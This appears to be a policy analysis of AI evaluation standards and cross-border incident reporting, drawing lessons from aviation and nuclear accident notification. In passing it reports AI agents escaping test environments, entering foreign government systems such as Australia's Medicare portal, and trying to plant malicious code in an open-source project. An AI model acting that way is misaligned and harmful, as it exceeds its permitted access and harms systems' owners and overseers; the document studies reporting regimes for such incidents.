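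Critics can object that AI tests are much weaker than the methods used in aircraft certification, to which Amodei compared his scheme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that experts have no consensus on how to design valid and reproducible capability tests. A mandatory test could therefore produce certificates that mean little and give the public false confidence. A clear failure would still be a good reason to block a model.

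The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, favours a more flexible approach. It says the right mix of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a capability threshold, where the developer will deploy it, and what expertise the developer already has. Specialists could then concentrate on the most worrying models while longer-term standards develop. But the developer would probably choose the mix, and a developer that underestimates its model's capabilities would also underestimate its need for outside testers.

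A mandatory scheme also needs enough testers and a way to tell good ones from bad. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) describes how other occupations do this through training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies. If testing becomes mandatory before such a profession exists, a few firms with close ties to developers could do most of the testing.

### For and against one standard

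A single standard would make it harder for developers to pick a lenient tester, but only if they also had to disclose every test they commissioned, since a lenient tester can run a standard test badly. Suppose a developer can choose among five testers, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the developer could publish only that tester's result. Countries can be lenient too. At the UN meeting, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that fragmented rules let developers move to places with weaker oversight.

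It would also avoid duplicated work. A developer that sells in 50 countries can't usefully give 50 institutes weeks of access to every new model, and most of those institutes couldn't afford to run the tests. Gill said that fragmented rules are hardest on small companies and on researchers and developers from low-income countries. Translating between existing rules is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the meeting that his firm had tried to do it with AI. He said that "transparency" in an ISO standard means a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means the company must provide evidence such as system logs.

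The main danger of a single standard is locking in the wrong test. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between one flagship model and the next. If a formal standard took three years to agree, its tests could be too easy by the time it was published. Governments could reduce this problem by standardising the method and letting a technical group replace the tasks, but someone would still have to notice when the method itself had stopped working.

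Developers would also train for the test, even without cheating, because any company will put more effort into the abilities and behaviours that decide whether it can sell its product. A model could learn to behave well in the standard scenarios without behaving well elsewhere. And if countries can adopt only what all of them accept, the common test might be weaker than the ones the best institutes use today. A developer could then cite its pass on that test to resist stricter ones.

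Different tests also catch problems that others miss. AISI's scenarios, for example, revealed a problem with Astra that did not appear in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding tasks. This is probably the best reason to keep several tests of loss of control, because nobody yet knows which situations matter most. This reason is weaker for well-understood tasks, where differences between testers are mostly a nuisance.

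### Identical tests, common reporting or mutual recognition

Results would be most comparable if every tester used the same tasks, harness and scoring rule, because any remaining difference would come from chance or mistakes. But many people would need to see the tasks, which increases the risk of leaks, and governments wouldn't share the most sensitive ones. Every tester would also have the same blind spots.

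Common reporting rules would let each country choose its own tests, as long as testers published the conditions in the table near the start of this discussion. The rules would cost little, and countries could adopt them soon. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports should also describe who the testers are, what access they had, and who reviewed their work. Most of the evaluation reports it examined left out important information, including conflicts of interest. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous biological data and successful jailbreaks. Even with perfect reporting, results from different tests may not be comparable, but readers would at least know that. In METR's case, they could also see which assumption produced each number.

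Mutual recognition would let a government accept a foreign laboratory's result without repeating the test. Costa Rica has proposed working towards this for testing, auditing and certification. Governments would first have to agree on how to accredit laboratories, and then check that the laboratories remained competent. One way to check would be to send each laboratory the same model, with a harmless ability that looks dangerous hidden in it, and see which ones found it. A laboratory that missed it would lose its accreditation until it improved. This would measure the laboratories' competence directly, which identical tests and reporting rules cannot do.

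Mutual recognition also demands the most trust. Testers of frontier models see trade secrets and sometimes newly discovered security flaws, and many work for governments that have intelligence services. The US government is unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory examine an unreleased American model, or to rely on that laboratory's findings about a Chinese model. Allies could plausibly start with mutual recognition of ordinary cyber and safeguard tests, for which they already share methods.

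For rivals, it is more realistic to start with common reporting rules, supplemented by a few shared tests on harmless tasks. Each side could run those tests on models that anyone can download, compare the results, and look for the cause of any difference. Neither would have to show the other an unreleased model or a dangerous question, and China could take part without joining NAAIMES.

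## Which AI incidents must already be reported, and to whom?

Several governments already require some AI companies to report serious incidents. Most of these rules apply when an incident involves deaths, injuries, damaged infrastructure or catastrophic risk, and the report goes to an authority in the same jurisdiction. None of the AI-specific rules compared here would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

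### The rules side by side

The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, which event triggers it, how long the company has to file it, and what happens if the company doesn't. The table also includes who has to report and whether near misses count.

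| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Near misses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (August 2026) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights rules, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | No | Fines |
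| EU AI Act, Article 55 (August 2025) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, incident measure | As Article 55, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers that signed the Code | As Article 55 | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Only indirectly | None of its own |
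| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
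| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Close to California's | Frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Illegal content, or a customer's illegal use of the service | Providers of services to the public | The relevant authorities | None stated | No | Under other laws |
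| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines (2026) | AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | "Immediately" | Yes | None; voluntary |
| India, guidelines from its cyber agency, CERT-In | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted exploitation | Mainly the organisations affected | CERT-In | 6 hours | No | None in the guidelines |

A company may have to follow several of these rules at once. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and caused a death, the developer would have 72 hours to report it in New York from next year, and 15 days in California unless more people were in imminent danger. It might also have to report it in the EU within ten days. The three authorities could receive their first reports almost two weeks apart.

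The rules in Asia are less suited to frontier developers. South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting incidents in the law or its decree. A draft notification for operators of high-performance models was out for consultation in the summer and may add one. India's cyber agency has added AI-assisted attacks to the events covered by its existing six-hour reporting rule. China's measures deal with what a model produces and what its customers do with it, so they barely address an agent that acts without instructions. China's general cyber reporting rules would matter more in such a case.

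### Did the EU postpone its reporting duty?

The EU's 2026 Omnibus law, in force since 27 July, did not change the start date of Article 73, the AI Act's duty to report incidents. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law delays most of the duties for high-risk systems in Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists Article 73 as in force from 2 August 2026, the original date.

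However, the duty may apply to few systems so far. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. A provider could argue that until then it has no high-risk system, so it has nothing to report. A regulator could reply that lawmakers could easily have delayed Article 73 too, but did not.

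The Omnibus changed who receives some reports. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* confirms that providers of high-risk systems in this category must report serious incidents directly to the Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used by police, border authorities, courts and some financial institutions. Two companies that sell products built on the same model could therefore report the same fault to different authorities. Article 73 requires national authorities to pass reports of serious incidents on to the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, so the Commission should eventually have both reports.

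For frontier developers, Article 55 matters more because it applies to the model itself, even if no one has built a high-risk product with it. The Omnibus did not delay this duty. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting, and the deadlines in the Code bind only the companies that signed it.

### What three US agencies ask developers to share

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 fit the events of that summer more closely than any of these laws do. Three of the ten practices concern reporting. As the National Law Review describes them, a developer should first tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including systems it used only to reach its target. The developer should also give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts, and share what it has learned with other model developers, evaluation firms and infrastructure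 providers. This is roughly what happened in July, when Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents and Irregular alerted other companies.

Developers should then meet their legal duties, such as cyber reports to CISA. After that, the agencies ask them to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a normal cyber report might cover only the break-in. Finally, developers should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

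These practices are voluntary, except where other laws already require them. The National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give developers a reason to follow them. But it advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the results confidential in court. A company that takes this advice may be slower to hand over the transcripts a victim needs.

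The practices name only American government recipients. The developer would notify a foreign government if the agent had attacked that government's own systems, but not if it had attacked only another country's.

TechRadar's article by the Mitiga executive criticises the practices from the victims' side. His first objection is that the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes manipulated agents. If such an agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would need the same logs and help as if the agent had acted on its own, but the developer could decide that the practices on control incidents don't apply. The break-in might still be reportable under cyber laws, but other developers might not learn how the model was manipulated, which they would need to know.

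His second objection is that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims was doing either when it was hit. The practices tell developers to notify victims, but give victims much less help with what to do next. For example, a developer should revoke the stolen credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and revoke the rest. He recommends that companies put notification terms in their contracts with AI suppliers and make sure developers can find the right contact. Having a contact that was easy to find would have helped Services Australia, which received OpenAI's email in a public mailbox. Contract terms would not help a victim that has no contract with the developer.

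NIST is working on some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident guidance and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST will also study which technical evidence AI incident reports should contain.

### Six hours, 15 days or no deadline

Other countries would find it hard to copy a single existing model. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting for serious incidents. Only six set a fixed deadline. The shortest is India's six hours, while the longest initial deadline in the EU's rules is 15 days. The other 21 provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to a later rule, or don't mention one.

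Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report. Only three have both a fixed deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Nine provisions apply to AI providers, but only three of those are binding and in force, all of them European. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

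Schwab and colleagues conclude that nobody can breach a reporting duty that sets no deadline. That seems too strong, because a company that waited three months would struggle to persuade a court that it had reported "without undue delay". But vague deadlines make a shared system harder to run, since authorities in two countries could each follow their own rules and still disagree about whether a warning was late.

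The definitions differ even more, partly because many countries have added AI to reporting channels built for other purposes. For example, Israel uses its channels for money laundering and privacy, and South Korea uses its channel for financial incidents. Adding AI to an existing channel is quick, and the authority already knows the companies it supervises. However, an AI incident may not trigger a report if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. Israel has partly solved this problem by telling financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

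Existing rules barely cover near misses, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report one. The EU's Code defines near misses, but the developer decides whether an event has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. The AI Office is then most likely to hear about it through an updated safety document. South Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to report as soon as they are concerned that an incident may occur. This is a much better trigger for an early warning, but the guidelines are voluntary and don't apply to model developers.

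India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of a penalty, and an Indian committee on AI in finance recommended a tolerant approach to encourage early disclosure. A company may hide a near miss if reporting it could lead to a fine, but it may not bother to report if it faces no penalty at all. A law could punish late reporting without using the report itself as grounds for punishment.

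### An agent enters a foreign government's server

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model. The model escapes its test environment, enters a server belonging to a foreign health ministry, and copies internal files. Nobody is hurt and the server keeps running.

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the Act generally excludes testing before a model is on the market, so Article 73 would not apply. The Code is more relevant because it covers a model's whole lifecycle and names cybersecurity breaches. A developer that had signed it might have to tell the AI Office within five days, if copying a few files counted as a serious breach and the company planned to sell the model in the EU. Even this duty to report would be doubtful for a research model that nobody intended to release,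 such as the one used in the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law would probably not apply, since nobody was injured. Its rule on deception covers an escape only if the model used deceptive techniques to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline but a similar trigger, so it would probably not apply either.

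If a Chinese company ran the same test, China's generative AI measures would not apply, because they exclude models that the company does not offer to the public in China. South Korea's guidelines would apply only to a financial company. If the server belonged to an Indian ministry, the ministry would have to tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing the intrusion.

| Regime | Who would hear from the developer | Does the rule send a warning abroad? |
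|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Possibly the AI Office, within five days | Only between EU bodies and member states |
| California | Probably nobody | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably nobody | No |
| China, generative AI measures | Nobody | No |
| South Korea | Nobody, unless a financial company ran the test | No |
| India | Nobody; the ministry itself would report | No |
| US agencies' practices | The ministry, CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Yes, to the victim, if the developer chooses to follow them |

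The foreign ministry would get a message only under the voluntary practices, and even those would not lead to a warning for other countries the same agent might have reached.

Defenders of the existing laws can reasonably answer that these laws serve a different purpose. California's emergency office is supposed to hear about dangers to Californians, and a US state is badly placed to conduct diplomacy. SB 53 lets the office pass reports to the federal government, which could warn an ally. Narrow reporting triggers also spare a small office from thousands of reports about harmless events. But nobody currently has a duty to warn foreign governments, and lawmakers who want them warned would need to create one.

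### Incidents during tests

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened during tests, which these laws cover poorly. California does require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A summary might reveal a pattern of escapes, but it would come far too late to serve as a warning.

The tester may also be someone other than the developer. Irregular supplied the environments for the tests in which Claude and Gemini reached real companies, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project. Duties on providers don't directly apply to either organisation, but the American practices do because the agencies addressed them to everyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents. A binding rule could also cover such testers by placing the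 reporting duty on whoever is running the agent and requiring them to tell the developer as well.

### Harm from several agents

Article 73 is poorly suited to incidents that no single system causes. In January, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for assuming that an incident involves one system and one failure. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up by reacting to one another, without instructions to coordinate. Each company could accurately report that its own software had worked as intended.

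Fernández Ashman and colleagues make a similar argument about harm that builds up over many small steps. The attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign split their work into tasks for Claude that each looked innocent on its own. Fernández Ashman and colleagues think the campaign would not clearly have been reportable under the draft, because no single task was a serious incident.

Broader definitions would solve only part of this problem, because someone also has to compare the reports. Every duty in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires an organisation to report on its own model, product or service. No body is responsible for combining reports from different developers, so three companies could each see a minor failure without anyone noticing that the failures had the same cause. A comparison of California's law with the EU's, cited in the same paper, found no way to combine related incidents that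 are too small to report separately. Financial regulators already require firms to group incidents and look for common causes, which suggests that this is feasible.

A combined record would, however, be an attractive target for spies, because it would describe working attacks and weaknesses in several companies' models.

### What the developer has not noticed

Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident, so they could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach. If the breach had met the criteria for reporting, the five-day deadline in the EU's Code would have fallen on 16 August and California's 15-day deadline on 26 August. Both dates are weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but the reports would have gone to EU or Californian authorities, not to the Australian government.

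If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in outright bans on certain AI uses and abilities, as 56% of the 127 prohibitions they examined don't specify who would notice a breach. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also warned that ordinary security tools, such as network and identity monitoring, can miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A reporting law would therefore need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents and keep their logs.

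Outsiders can sometimes notice what the developer has missed, as Hugging Face did. California requires its emergency office to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found that the EU's draft guidelines give users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. To trace the model involved in an incident reported by an outsider, an authority would also need the power to make large developers check their logs.

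## How do countries notify one another of air accidents?

When a foreign airliner crashes, the country where the crash happened must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based. This rule is in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) first adopted in 1951. ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states, including the United States and China. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that ICAO's standards bind every member unless a majority objects, but that a single state can depart from a standard if it tells ICAO how its practice differs.

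### Accidents and serious incidents

An event counts as an air accident if somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers structural damage that would normally need a major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. The event must happen between the time people board the aircraft to fly and the time they have all left it.

A serious incident is an event with a high probability of an accident, and ICAO notes that it differs from an accident only in its result. To identify one, investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, and they consider only the defences that remained. The incident was serious if few or no defences remained or if only luck prevented an accident, and ordinary if several remaining defences would have had to fail at the same time.

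This test would work reasonably well for AI near misses. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project in July, the main defence left was the maintainer's refusal, so the attempt would probably count as serious even though it did no known harm. The US agencies' definition of a near miss is less helpful to a developer making this decision, because it doesn't cover which defences remained.

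### The first message and what follows

The annex sets no deadline in hours for the first message, but the sender must use the quickest suitable means and must not wait for missing details. The message has 13 items, including the aircraft's model and serial number, the time and place, the casualties, any dangerous goods on board, and a way to reach the investigators at any time.

The country where a serious incident happened may not know about it. The country where the aircraft is registered, or where its operator is based, must then notify the country where the incident happened and the countries where the aircraft was designed and manufactured. If an aircraft crashes in the country where it is registered, that country notifies the other countries involved.

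| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Usually the country where the event happened | "With a minimum of delay" |
| Information about the aircraft and crew | Countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture | As soon as possible after a notification from abroad |
| Preliminary report on an accident | Investigating country | 30 days, or as soon as information is available if it directly affects safety |
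| Comments on the draft final report | The other countries involved | Usually 30 days, or 60 on request |
| Final report | Investigating country | 12 months, if possible |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | Country that received it | 90 days |

The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. They can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and take part in discussions of the cause. They need the lead country's consent to disclose findings, but they may report to their own governments so that the governments can act on a danger. A country whose citizens died can send an expert with more limited rights.

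The notification list leaves out countries whose only link to the accident is that they fly the same aircraft model. They usually hear about a fault from the manufacturer or the authority that certified the design.

### Why investigators don't assign blame

The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. Any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate from the investigation, because pilots, mechanics and companies may stop talking openly to investigators if their statements can later be used against them.

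The annex therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings, private medical information, investigators' opinions and draft reports for purposes other than the investigation. A court or another designated authority can still release a record if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Before releasing one for a trial or disciplinary case, the authority must be satisfied that an important disputed fact cannot be established without the record. Among other factors, it considers whether there is evidence of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

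Countries must publish the final report but must not release cockpit audio to the public. ICAO recommends that they limit the report's use as evidence of blame, though police can run their own investigation.

### Near misses that would otherwise go unreported

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

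The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that an agency that punished pilots could not also receive the reports. NASA, the US space agency, does not punish pilots, and in April 1976 it began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA funds the system, which accepts voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

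NASA removes the names of people and companies before sharing a report. The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that the reporter must also have had no violation on record for the previous five years, and must file within 10 days of the event or of when they should have become aware of it.

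If a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, such as an airport or manufacturer. NASA (2016) counted 164 alerts between January 2015 and June 2016: 59 Alert Bulletins and 105 For Your Information Notices. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. It also publishes a newsletter and a database so other airlines and countries can learn from the reports.

By one older count, NASA had received over 1.4 million reports and issued more than 6,000 alerts, roughly one for every 230 reports, and had never revealed a reporter's identity. Most reports are therefore useful mainly when combined with others, and someone has to pay analysts to read them. Because people choose what to report, the totals can't show how common a problem is. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to find weak signals and form hypotheses.

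The EU also has voluntary reporting, but makes some reports compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, aviation staff must report certain occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has up to 72 hours after it becomes aware to tell its authority, according to *Regulation 376/2014*, a page on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library. The authority may therefore not hear until six days after staff become aware. National authorities must pass safety-significant information to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, so a problem in one country can lead to action in the others.

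### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had given a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

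The same aircraft had behaved similarly the day before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew used two switches to cut power to the automatic trim system and landed safely. By Annex 13's test this looks like a serious incident, because an accident was credible and the crew had few defences left. But the crew left some of the most important symptoms out of the maintenance log, and the airline put the aircraft back into service.

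Notification after the crash worked well. Indonesia was the country of occurrence, registry and operator, and the United States was the country of design and manufacture. American investigators joined the Indonesian inquiry, with advisers from Boeing and the FAA. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency order based on it. Boeing told airlines about MCAS by name a few days later. Indonesia published its preliminary report on 28 November, 30 days after the crash.

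The FAA's order relied on pilots to recognise the fault and use the same cut-off switches. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee describes an FAA analysis from December 2018, which estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The regulator best placed to judge the danger had therefore estimated within weeks that it was serious, and still considered the interim measure sufficient.

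On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again activated MCAS. The crew used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An earlier notification would probably not have prevented this crash, since Ethiopian Airlines had already received the warning in November. Indonesia's final report on the first crash came too late to prevent the second, although it met the 12-month target by a few days.

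China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off. Indonesia did so the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. Canada had acted on similar satellite data a few hours earlier.

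These countries did not need a final report or permission from the United States to bar the aircraft from their airspace or stop their airlines from flying it. That independence was valuable because Boeing had an interest in keeping its aircraft flying and the FAA had approved the design. Investigators' later findings supported the groundings, though critics could fairly say that the first countries acted before they knew the cause of the second crash. If those countries had been wrong, the result would have been some cancelled flights.

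The courts dealt with the question of blame. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle the case.

### Late and missing reports

Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. Many countries do worse. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) cites figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, 57% led to a published final report, leaving about 116 without one. Some of those investigations may have been unfinished when IATA counted.

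IATA later put the share of completed reports at 63% for accidents from 2019 to 2023, but it is unclear which reports count as completed. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes them as completed in line with international requirements, while UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities* describes them as completed on time. If the figure counts only reports completed on time, some of the other 37% may have been late rather than missing. UBC gives rates of 19% for Africa and 81% for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

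Criminal proceedings are the most common cause of late reports, according to Stovold and colleagues, who advise insurers and so have a professional interest in prompt ones. Other causes are national security, a lack of money or expertise, and governments that would be investigating themselves. ICAO has acknowledged that some countries ended investigations or handed them to other bodies, and that some of these cases produced no report.

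In March 2026 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted an amendment to Annex 13, most of which applies from November 2028. The amendment clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. It also encourages a country with a conflict of interest to hand the inquiry to someone else or invite outside observers, but it adds no penalties.

Air travel remains very safe despite these gaps. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Manufacturers and regulators can evidently fix many problems without waiting for a report, though the low accident rate doesn't show that missing reports are harmless.

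### What would carry over to AI

The duty to involve the country of design is probably the most useful part of Annex 13 for AI. If Australia had discovered the Medicare breach, a similar rule would have required it to tell the United States, and the United States to share what it knew about the model. Australia had not noticed the breach, so the rule for unknown incidents would have applied instead, requiring the United States to tell Australia. The US government could do that only if OpenAI had told it first, so an international duty of this kind would also need a domestic duty for companies to report incidents to their government.

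AI could also have a system for reporting near misses, run by a body that can't punish the people who report. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, though, because there are many thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of companies that train frontier models. A detailed account of a test could easily reveal the company and even the team. A government could protect people who report from penalties, but it couldn't guarantee their anonymity.

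The aviation system works partly because people notice when an airliner crashes, and investigators can recover the wreckage and have the flight recorders read in another country. These conditions have no equivalent in AI, where an agent can enter a server without the owner noticing, and the best record of what it did is usually on the developer's computers. A foreign investigator would have to ask for that record, and the developer might refuse because it contains trade secrets or working attack methods.

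Grounding aircraft also depends on certification. Regulators know which aircraft exist, who operates them and which design each one follows, so it is clear which aircraft a grounding order covers. Most governments will have no certificate to withdraw from an AI model unless they adopt licensing like the scheme Amodei proposed in June. Even if they could withdraw a certificate, they could not recall copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

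Finally, aviation investigators usually agree on what would count as an explanation. They can test a sensor and reconstruct a flight from recorded data. They still sometimes disagree about the cause. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults for the false sensor reading on Flight 302, while American and French investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. But they all agreed that the MCAS software had pushed the nose down, so Boeing could fix it while they argued about the sensor. Investigators may agree on everything an AI agent did and still not know which change would stop it from doing the same thing again.

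## How do countries notify one another of nuclear accidents?

A nuclear accident can be easier for a government to hide than an airliner crash. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon, but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km from Chernobyl.

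Forsmark's staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. When other places in Scandinavia reported similar readings, Swedish experts used the wind direction to trace the cloud to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident. At 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS admitted in a few sentences that there had been an accident.

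The delay left other countries less time to protect their people. For example, iodine tablets protect the thyroid best if people take them shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland began handing them out on 29 April, after its own stations had measured the cloud, and eventually reached more than 10 million children.

Both sides in the Cold War soon wanted a treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, called for one in early May, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system on 14 May. Experts could start from voluntary guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published in 1985. IAEA members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear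 Accident* (1986).

### What the convention requires

A country must notify others of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiation safety in another country. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies this rule to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems to include reactors on submarines. It also covers fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive isotopes used in medicine, industry, farming, research and spacecraft.

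| Step | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| First notification, with the nature, time and place of the accident | Country responsible for the facility, to the IAEA and the countries that may be affected | "Forthwith" |
| Passing on the notification | IAEA, to parties to the convention, its own members, other countries at risk and relevant international organisations | "Forthwith" |
| Details that help others limit the harm | Country responsible | "Promptly", with later updates |
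| Passing on the details | IAEA, to any party, member or relevant organisation that asks | "Promptly" |
| Answers to an affected country's questions | Country responsible | "Promptly", as far as reasonably practicable |

A country reporting a nuclear accident sends details including the assumed cause, the amount and chemical form of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures outside the site, and a forecast of how the release will behave. It sends only what it knows at the time, and can mark information as confidential.

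The convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't say how much radiation would be significant abroad. The country that had the accident makes the first judgement on both, although it has a reason to play the accident down.

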